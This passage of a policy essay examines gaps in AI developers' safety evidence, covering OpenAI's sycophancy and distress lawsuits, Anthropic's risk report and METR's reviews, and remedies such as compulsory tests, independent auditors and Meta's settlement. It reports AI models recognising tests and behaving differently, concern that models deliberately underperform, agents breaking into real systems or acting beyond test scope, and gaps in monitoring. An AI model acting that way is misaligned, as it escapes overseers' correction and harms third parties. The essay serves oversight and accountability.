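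The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies' answers to such orders are normally confidential, and the public may wait years for a summary. A similar study of social media and video services began in December 2020 and led to a report in September 2024. The orders do not require a company to start measuring anything, but a company that has no figures has to tell the FTC so, which would settle whether the evidence is unpublished or does not exist.

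### What the lawsuits say about testing

Several lawsuits accuse OpenAI of releasing models before it knew they were safe. In suits filed in November 2025, lawyers for users and families said the company had designed GPT-4o to entangle people emotionally and had rushed it to market without adequate safeguards. Fortune quotes the lawyer Matthew Bergman as saying that OpenAI put "emotional manipulation over ethical design". The A/B test of HH partly supports this, because staff chose the version that users returned to most. But OpenAI withdrew it within days, and choosing a popular version does not show that the company planned to manipulate people.

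In October 2026 eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI that share long passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of rushing from one model to the next with too little safety testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers and other insiders. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

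Individuals filed further suits the same week. Tech Justice Law describes one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who allegedly came to believe through conversations with ChatGPT that life was suffering and death was freedom. The family says Habib had no history of mental health problems, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. In other suits, two adults say that months of manipulation by the chatbot led to psychosis. These are the plaintiffs' accounts, and the police finding does not show that the chatbot caused Habib's death.

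OpenAI disputes such accounts. In the Raine case, it said the lawsuit contained "selective portions of his chats that require more context", according to PolitiFact, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If that figure is right, OpenAI was able to count the helpful replies in one user's chat history, and it could count harmful replies the same way.

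The missing tests may help the states more than the families, because a family still has to prove that ChatGPT caused the injury. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, so it could help them to show that the company had not measured a harm when it told parents the product was safe. OpenAI can easily answer general complaints about "insufficient" testing with a list of tests, so it would be stronger to name the sycophancy test it lacked in April 2025 and the search for distress it had not begun.

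### Which gaps were chosen

The form the crisis took in spring 2025 was probably due in part to a failure of foresight. OpenAI's researchers expected the chatbot's voice to create attachment, but found that the amount of use mattered instead. Few people seem to have predicted that an assistant for homework and coding would persuade some users that they had made a great discovery. Even so, Replika had already shown that vulnerable people would rely on a chatbot, and Bing had shown that long conversations could go wrong.

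Staff had raised the problem of sycophancy before the launch, so releasing HH without a test for it was a choice. The motive looks more like haste and a preference for popular results than a wish to avoid what the test would show, because work on the test had already begun.

OpenAI's failure to search conversations for distress is the most suspicious of the gaps. It had the conversations, the staff and an old warning, and from early 2023 it measured how often people came back to the product. Meta also had the means to study a harm that its staff had raised, and those were two of the features that marked its non-collection as deliberate. But nobody has produced a message in which an OpenAI manager or lawyer rejected the search because of what it might find. After the emails and press reports, the company began to look, and it published numbers that made headlines. Neglect is the better explanation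 so far, though records of rejected proposals from 2020 to 2025 could change that.

The gaps in testing for sycophancy, psychosis, mania and emotional attachment have at least partly closed. Long-term research on users' health is still lacking, and the reasons may become harder to excuse as time passes. OpenAI has known since March 2025 that its heaviest users had the worst outcomes, and it has had the users and the experimental methods to find out why. Its commercial incentives work against doing so. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because the safer model was not connecting with users, and the accompanying goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

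## Worked case: tests and logs for severe risks

The most severe risks of AI have not yet caused a catastrophe, so evidence about them has to come from tests and from logs of how models behave. One such risk is catastrophic misuse, in which someone uses a model to help make a weapon or attack computer systems. Another is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and might sabotage their work or escape their control.

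Developers publish far more about these risks than about psychological harm, so an expected-evidence list will have fewer blank rows. An investigator therefore has to spend more time checking whether the published tests could have found the danger.

### What developers promise and what has appeared

Most leading developers publish a safety framework that lists the dangers they will test for and what they will do if a test finds one. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their frameworks.

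Promises about models that only a company's own staff use are newer. System cards usually leave such models out because the company has not released them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers them, including the company's most capable model at the time. It describes automated reviews of logs from staff use, training and testing. It also describes barriers meant to block some actions, and Anthropic's review of a model before staff start using it.

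Outsiders have also had some access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni recall that Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI similar to an employee's.

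The table marks a selection of items that an outsider could reasonably have expected.

| Expected evidence | Developer | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Late | A short one came after three weeks and a longer one after three months |
| System card for GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | Missing | The company said the model did not need one |
| Safety report on Grok 4 | xAI | Late | It came after six weeks |
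| Persuasion as a tracked risk | OpenAI | Dropped | The company removed it from its framework in April 2025 |
| Assessment of models that only staff use | Anthropic | Published | The public version omits some examples |
| Discovery of break-ins during tests | Anthropic | Late | One from January 2026 came to light in August |
| Effect of test awareness on Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Not found | The system card gives its frequency |

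### Late system cards and a dropped risk

All three late or missing reports in the table date from 2025. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release, which is a poor reason to delay a safety report because the public could already use the model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, that is, not among the most capable. This was a better reason, because two days later OpenAI released a stronger model, o3, with a system card. If o3 lacked a dangerous ability, GPT-4.1 probably lacked it too. OpenAI later put some of GPT-4.1's safety results on a public web page.

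An adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities before launch, although it had published no results. If so, only the report was late, but a late report still leaves users and officials without the evidence in the weeks when they decide whether to rely on a model. SB 53 now forbids such delays for the models it covers.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework matters more for non-collection, because a company that no longer tracks a risk has less reason to keep measuring it. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating influence operations. Those steps can catch people already misusing a model, but they do not measure how persuasive the next model will be.

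Five months later, Google added harmful manipulation to its own framework, so at least one rival thought the risk worth tracking. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires it to analyse harmful manipulation. OpenAI may therefore continue this work and report the results to the AI Office instead of the public.

### Weaker promises to pause

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The reviewers said these three companies and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified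 danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts".

The grades are harder to interpret because they rest largely on public documents and on a survey that only five companies completed. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and none had answered the survey, so their grades may be low partly because they had not published all their work. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who release their models' weights, because the businesses that use those models add their own safety controls. The reviewers included prominent critics of the industry, but anyone can check the finding about pauses by comparing old and new versions of the companies' frameworks.

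Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the changes to the company's policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had complained that the third version abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance of safety. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei considers the change necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argues that a careful company has far more influence over the rest of the industry if its models are among the best, and he lists costly choices Anthropic has made for safety, such as strong safeguards against biological weapons.

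Weakening a promise to pause could make testing better or worse. A pause is a very expensive fix in the earlier calculation, so a company that must stop its most important project when a test finds danger has a strong reason to choose a weak test or put off a good one. Dropping the promise removes some of that temptation, but a bad result may then change nothing. An investigator should therefore check separately whether the company has kept the test, the threshold and the promised response. Anthropic's August report, for example, includes new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons.

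Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding about models in internal use. SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise little in such a document. Amodei defended this document, too, on grounds of flexibility. Anthropic still has its fuller policy, but a regulator may find it harder to enforce promises that appear only there.

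The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI closed its preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and that senior staff in existing teams took over its subjects, including biology and cybersecurity. The change won't necessarily reduce testing, and specialists may do it better. The next few system cards will be more informative than the staff chart, because they should show whether the same tests continue.

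### METR's review of Anthropic's case

The most detailed public argument about whether a developer's tests could find misalignment is about Anthropic's. In its August report, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity aspects, notes that the company's previous rating was "very low".

Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, and that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm. It then argues that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Finally, it argues that monitoring and other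 safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

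Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that the company left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is withholding rather than non-collection, because Anthropic had recorded the examples and shown them to an outside reviewer. It may have had a good reason to leave them out, since a detailed account of gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them. But a company can usually say how well its monitoring works overall without describing the gaps.

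Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on the internal report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion but could not search for misalignment themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions changed before publication.

### Limited ability or a thorough search

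A developer can conclude that a model is low-risk because the model could not cause a catastrophe, or because a good search found no sign that it would try. An invented example shows why the difference matters. Let m be the probability that a model is severely misaligned, and c the probability that a severely misaligned model could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards. The risk is then

m × c

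If c is 1 percent, the risk is at most 1 percent even if the model is certainly misaligned, so nobody needs to know m. Suppose the next model is much more capable and c rises to 40 percent. If we know only that m is between 0 and 50 percent, the risk could be anything from 0 to 20 percent. Only a search that can find misalignment will narrow that range, and a developer that relied on its earlier models' limited ability may not have one ready.

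METR's agreement with Anthropic depends mostly on a low c, so it may not apply to later models. The evidence for a low c also depends on tests. A model that deliberately did badly on them would look less capable than it was, which is why Anthropic's argument begins with hidden abilities. Tests can also become too easy, even when models don't underperform on purpose. According to the cybersecurity commentary, models now score too near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI could automate research for those tests to measure further progress.

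METR looked at that subject more closely in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This time METR had extensive access to internal data, but the public saw less of the evidence METR relied on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence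 had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check which one is right.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 report, which used a staff survey to argue that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative, and therefore reassuring, response. The survey also had a small sample and coarse questions. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. This lack of reports is better evidence than it would be for hidden harms, because many people outside the company were using the model and would have had reason to publicise such a success.

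Misalignment is also hard to test for because models can often tell that they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every one. For this reason, METR (2026) had already questioned in March how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were.

Anthropic does measure how often this happens. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the automated test conversations, Anthropic's tools found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. But cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The model could have become more careful in some of these conversations and less careful in others,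 or changed in the same direction in all of them, and the tests would look too reassuring only where it became more careful.

Anthropic may not be avoiding that question, since there are hardly any good methods for answering it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

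### What Anthropic found when it searched its logs

Events in the summer of 2026 tested how well developers could find dangerous behaviour in their own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

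Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff found the incidents. They first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which they thought Claude might have reached the internet. They mistakenly left out a set of transcripts, and noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR in August. That set contained a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

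Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The scan was far larger, but finding four known incidents again is a limited test of how well it detects them. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Staff also knew what those incidents looked like when they designed the scan. Planting varied, invented incidents among the transcripts would test it better.

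The logs already existed, so this was a failure to analyse them. Nothing suggests Anthropic was avoiding the answer, since it widened the search and published what it found. The episode shows that preparing records for an outsider can reveal a gap that staff had overlooked.

Outside testers also found dangerous behaviour directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the 21 percent rate does not apply to ordinary use.

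Anthropic's explanation of such incidents has changed. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, the company called the break-ins "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled this better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security but also two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both problems in earlier system cards. Pre-release tests had therefore detected these tendencies but had not shown what they would lead to.

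Anthropic's August report discloses other lapses, including an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in the classifiers the company uses against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. If nobody was monitoring those agents, a later search of the monitoring records would find no misconduct, whatever the agents had done. An investigator should therefore ask what share of internal use each monitor covers and how long it has been running before asking what it found.

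Monitoring may also become less informative as models change, even if a company keeps every log. Many monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Korbak and colleagues write that the chain of thought is becoming less useful for monitoring the most advanced models from OpenAI and other companies, and they quote a similar public statement from a senior colleague.

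### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Korbak and colleagues wrote their letter after OpenAI dismissed them around the start of October 2026. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of how its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe.

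OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

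Each researcher gave a different account:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.
- Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The letter says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.
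- Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

OpenAI's account and Korbak's could both be true. Someone whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator can still share something against company rules, and "the way I communicated" could refer to that. The letter suggests a more specific disagreement about whether the rules were clear, because it says the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along. The messages to METR and the rules in force when Korbak sent them could largely settle the question, but neither is public.

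The episode therefore does not establish that OpenAI punished anyone for looking for problems. OpenAI also invited METR in, and METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August, which is evidence that the company had tolerated such work. According to the letter, 394 employees had taken a public position by signing a petition for pacing the development of advanced AI.

If the remaining employees believe that talking to an outside evaluator can get them fired, they will do less of it, whatever OpenAI's real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI's silence about the details makes this more likely, because staff cannot tell which conduct to avoid. The company may have had ordinary legal reasons for saying little about former employees, but it could publish clear rules for working with evaluators without discussing anyone's case. Korbak and colleagues ask for such rules in their letter.

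So far, the evidence that staff now fear speaking up comes mainly from the three people who left, who say this of their former colleagues. They knew the company well, but they had a dispute with it. It would be better evidence if staff were raising fewer concerns, or proposing fewer studies of possible dangers, than in the months before October. Even that would be ambiguous, because staff may also raise fewer concerns when there are fewer problems.

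Evaluators' access is easier to check. The three researchers fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow what outside auditors can see. That fear will look mistaken if evaluators soon have the employee-like access Altman promised and staff can answer their questions without seeking approval each time. If evaluators' access shrinks, an investigator should ask who decided to reduce it and what the evaluators had been asking.

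## How to get the missing data collected

The remedy has to fit the reason the data is missing. A company that fears the results of a test will not run it just because somebody else offers to pay, and a fine will not help much if nobody yet knows how to measure the harm.

Cost is the easiest reason to deal with. American drug companies used to do few studies in children, who are a small market. Since 1997 the FDA has been able to send a company a written request for the studies it wants. A company that carries them out gets six more months free of generic competition, even if the drug doesn't work in children, so it has no reason to hope for a particular answer.

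If no good measure exists, a government can pay university researchers to develop one. If staff run out of time before every launch, a rule can require a minimum period between finishing a model and releasing it. If a study exists but nobody outside the company has seen it, ordering the company to publish it is enough. A company that fears the answer is harder to deal with, because it can obey many rules and still avoid finding out.

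### Seven kinds of policy

Ezell and Bucknall sort the possible responses into seven categories. For each, the table gives an example from another industry and a way a reluctant firm could comply without learning anything.

| Policy | How it could work | Example elsewhere | How a firm could comply and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better scientific oversight | Firms register studies before they begin | Registers of drug trials | Plan no study of the worrying harm |
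| Changed liability and immunity rules | Firms that come forward pay less | The EPA's 1991 cap on penalties for chemical makers that handed over old studies | Search old files and start nothing new |
| Outside risk assessment | Someone else tests the product | Crash tests by US insurers' research institute | Agree only to a narrow assessment |
| Limits on confidentiality | Internal records become public | Minnesota's 1998 tobacco settlement | Write less down |
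| Protection for people who report risks | Staff can speak without losing their jobs or licences | US aviation authorities waive penalties for many accidental violations that pilots promptly report | Keep data on harm away from most staff |
| New legal privileges | Courts cannot use certain safety reviews | US hospitals' confidential reports to patient safety organisations | Carry out reviews and ignore them |
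| Compulsory experiments | Firms must run specified tests | Drug trials before sale | Choose a test that cannot find the harm |

Only compulsory experiments directly require a firm to produce new evidence. Whistleblower protection and limits on confidentiality reveal evidence that already exists, and either could lead a cautious firm to produce less of it. Both are still worth keeping because they also expose decisions not to test, but they work better alongside a duty to test.

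### Who writes a compulsory test

Regulators and developers can divide the work of creating safety tests. A regulator that wrote every test itself would struggle to keep up with models that change every few months, while a developer working alone would be tempted to choose a weak test. Instead, the regulator names the harm, the group of users and the lowest rate of harm the test must be able to detect. The developer then designs the test, and an outsider plants known cases to check whether the test detects them.

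The most important part of a testing rule is the rate of harm that a clean result must exclude. If a rule says only that developers must "assess emotional dependence", a developer could comply by studying 100 users with a method that recognises 80 percent of cases and finding none. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 / (100 × 0.8), or 3.75 percent. If the rule required a clean result to exclude a rate above one in 1,000, the developer would need 3 / (0.001 × 0.8), or 3,750 users. The rule should also say how long to follow them, because dependence may take months to develop.

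If a test never changes, firms have a reason to prepare for that test alone. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did well. A regulator of AI would need to change its tests regularly and keep some cases secret, particularly because models can often recognise when they are being tested.

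Who pays evaluators also affects how reliable their findings are. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) criticizes leaving safety checks on advanced AI largely to the companies and the evaluators they hire. An evaluator who depends on a developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a solution in Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories also cut their pollution.

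This experiment is unusually good evidence that an audit system can be repaired. But it changed several things at once, and chimney smoke is much easier to measure than a chatbot's effect on mental health. Assigning AI evaluators and paying them from a common fund is still worth trying, provided there are enough qualified evaluators to choose from.

### What outside researchers need

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) found that many AI companies allowed red teaming, but none gave researchers access to data on how people used their products. It calls this a "use case information gap". Researchers could therefore show that a chatbot could give bad medical advice, but not whether it often did.

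Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers to assess risks but sets no minimum conditions for outside research. British and American proposals on access were not binding. Social media regulation offers a stronger precedent. The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a regulator obtain data from the largest platforms to study risks to society.

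Researchers could analyze conversations without reading them. A researcher could write the analysis, and the company could run it on its own servers and release only the totals. An independent engineer would have to check that the company had run the analysis on all the relevant data. Researchers could still count only what the company had recorded, so a right of access should let them ask for a new field in the logs, such as whether a safety filter intervened, and get a written reason if the company refuses.

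Testers who use an ordinary account face a different problem, because the company can close the account or sue them for breaching its terms. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, saying that their tool collected users' data without permission. The following year the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account, and it doesn't cover the large share of AI research that is unrelated to security.

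Legal protection for AI testers would have to stop companies both from suing them and from closing their accounts. In return, the testers could agree to leave other people's data alone and to tell the company about a dangerous flaw before publishing it. The company should not decide who qualifies, because it could exclude the researchers it most wants to avoid.

### What Meta has to measure after its settlement

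Meta's August 2026 settlement combines several of these remedies. Less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, California, the company agreed to pay state governments up to $17.1 billion and to restrict teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories joined the main agreement, and Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Meta (2026) gives the total as 52 attorneys general, including Texas's. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the judge entered the main agreement as a court judgment the same day.

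Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. According to the privacy group EPIC, the states' case had relied heavily on the company's own research and internal messages, obtained through discovery. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that having such research is a legal risk. The agreement partly counters that lesson by requiring Meta to measure some things.

For example, Meta must regularly evaluate how often teenagers see age-inappropriate content or have harmful experiences on its platforms. It must also check users' ages and keep the share of teenagers it mistakes for adults within set limits. If Meta buys an age check from another company, the limits after one year are 10 percent of those aged 16 and 17 and 3 percent of those aged 13 to 15. If Meta develops the check itself, the limits for the same groups are 14 and 7 percent after one year, and 10 and 5 percent after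 two.

These limits work like a required detection power, so they are much harder to meet with a token effort than a promise to "assess" users' ages. But they leave out teenagers who trick the check, though Meta must take separate steps against that. They also don't cap how many adults the system can mistake for teenagers, so a system that classed everybody as a teenager would pass. Meta has commercial reasons not to do that, but wrongly restricted adults can only appeal.

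An independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of attorneys general must both approve, will check whether Meta keeps to the agreement. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), the auditor can question staff, see raw data, internal documents and messages, and take concerns directly to the states. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

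The auditor can see only information that is relevant to the agreement and not privileged, so a lawyer's message telling researchers to drop a study could be excluded on both grounds. The auditor can check Meta's count of harmful experiences but has no general power under the agreement to order a study of whether Instagram makes teenagers depressed. Meta says the audits will be annual for five years, but most of its obligations last for ten, so later failures may be harder to notice.

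The public will see even less. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, though JURIST says there will be public summaries. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wants independent measurement of the harm young people experience. The auditor can make Meta's figures more trustworthy, but accurate figures will not satisfy Béjar if Meta has chosen a poor measure of harm.

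A new research foundation may be able to study effects that the auditor cannot. Meta says it will share "consented user data" with the foundation for independent research into teenagers' wellbeing. If volunteers also answered questions about their sleep and mood, researchers could compare the answers with records of the volunteers' online activity.

Consent protects users, but it can distort the results. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 teenagers have been harmed, and 10 percent of the harmed teenagers agree to share their data, compared with 20 percent of the others. The sample would then include 100 harmed teenagers and 1,800 others. Only 5.3 percent of the sample would have been harmed, about half the true share. Researchers could correct part of the error if Meta also gave them totals for everyone who refused, such as hours of use by age. As Meta describes the arrangement, the foundation does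 not get access to rejected research proposals.

About $5 billion of the money depends on whether Meta's rivals accept similar restrictions and payments. This condition could reduce the disadvantage of acting alone. Platformer accused Meta of presenting a prisoner's dilemma with YouTube and TikTok as moral leadership. Meta describes the condition as covering time limits, night-time blocks, age checks and money. If that description is complete, YouTube and TikTok could meet the condition without accepting an auditor or sharing data with researchers.

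### The privacy cost

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks the agreement is bad for all users. It objects that the agreement obliges Meta to collect, analyse and keep more information about people for ten years, partly so that the auditor has something to examine (EFF, 2026). Meta must look for adults who behave like teenagers, match accounts that may belong to the same person and monitor teenagers' messaging for suspicious contacts. The agreement does not stop the attorneys general from seeking this information for their own law enforcement purposes.

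EFF is right that a duty to measure harm can become a duty to watch people. The agreement requires Meta to delete data it collects only for age checks after "a reasonable period of time", but does not define that period. Some of the monitoring is meant to protect children from adults who contact them, which Meta could not do without looking at who contacts whom. But counting harmful experiences requires a random sample, not a permanent file on every teenager.

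Rules for AI developers could separate the two uses. They could require a developer to count signs of distress in a sample of conversations, delete the text after a fixed time and keep the totals for years. They could also forbid the police to use the sample. Without this ban, people in trouble may stop confiding in the chatbot, and the count would fall even if distress had not.

### Protection for firms that look

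Part of Meta's agreement eases the child-privacy duties that gave the company's lawyers a reason to keep researchers from learning users' ages. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* explains that the states gave up their child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs to build a model that detects children covered by those duties. Meta's duty to develop and test a prototype within a year depends on that release.

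The protection is narrow. Meta may use this data to develop, train and test the model, but not for advertising. The agreement also does not release claims by individuals, schools or other government bodies, so some legal risk remains. A similar exchange could suit an AI developer that says privacy law stops it from studying young users. The regulator would allow the study, and the developer would have to carry it out.

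The idea has had a longer trial in American environmental law. More than 20 states passed laws protecting companies that audited their own compliance with pollution rules, starting with Oregon in 1993. Some laws gave privilege, which keeps the audit report out of court. Others gave companies immunity from some or all penalties for violations they reported and corrected. The EPA opposed privilege, but from 1995 it reduced fines for companies that found, disclosed and fixed their own violations.

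The results were mixed. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's policy with those the agency found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, often failures to file paperwork. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement or if state law gave them immunity. Both studies looked at what companies disclosed, so they cannot show how many more audits took place or how many reports stayed secret.

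Still, this evidence favours immunity, which rewards a company for telling the regulator what it found, over privilege, which can reward it for keeping the report to itself. The evidence also suggests that immunity works better when companies expect an inspection anyway.

A regulator could waive fines for a harm that an AI developer finds, reports and repairs by a deadline. People the product has already injured should still be able to obtain the results, so that protecting the developer does not leave them worse off. The regulator could limit the waiver to studies of harms it has listed, to avoid receiving many trivial reports.

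### Assuming the worst about an untested risk

Another approach is to put manufacturers that don't test their products at a disadvantage in court. Wendy Wagner proposed that if a manufacturer never ran basic tests on a product, courts should presume that the product can cause the plaintiff's kind of injury unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Unlike the existing sanctions for lost records, this presumption would apply when a firm never ran the tests.

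In the earlier invented example, a presumption that raised victims' chance of proving their case from 30 to 80 percent would make testing cheaper than not testing. If the repair were very expensive, a regulator would still have to require both the test and the repair.

Regulators can use milder assumptions than courts. Since 1996, US pesticide law has required the EPA to add a tenfold margin of safety for infants and children unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. If the limit for a child would otherwise be 10 micrograms of a chemical a day, it is 1 microgram until somebody supplies the data. The chemical can stay on the market, but its maker has a good reason to pay for the study.

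An AI regulator could do something similar by assuming the highest rate of harm that a developer's data cannot rule out. If a test detected every harm, a study of 300 users that found none would bring the assumed rate down to 1 percent, and a study of 3,000 would bring it down to 0.1 percent. The regulator could set limits on the product according to that rate. A test that often misses harm would rule out less, so the developer would gain very little from using it.

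Such a rule will sometimes treat a harmless product as harmful. If 80 of every 100 untested products are safe, presuming harm will burden the developers of those 80 in order to catch the other 20. That may be acceptable when the test is cheap and the danger is grave, but it would be unfair when nobody knows how to measure the harm. The regulator should therefore publish the list of tests in advance, and a developer should be able to avoid the presumption by showing that a test was impossible. Courts should use the presumption only to decide who has to supply evidence, not as evidence that the product is harmful.

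### Small developers, dangerous results and tests for show

A $2 million test would take 0.4 percent of annual revenue from a company that earns $500 million, and 40 percent from one that earns $5 million. If every developer had to run it, the largest might end up with fewer competitors. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that better documentation of risk management can reduce costs as well as increase safety. That is plausible where a small company builds on a larger one's model and can reuse its test results, but the small company would still have to test whatever it changed. A regulator could base the duty to test on the number of users and the severity of the harm, and run common tests itself.

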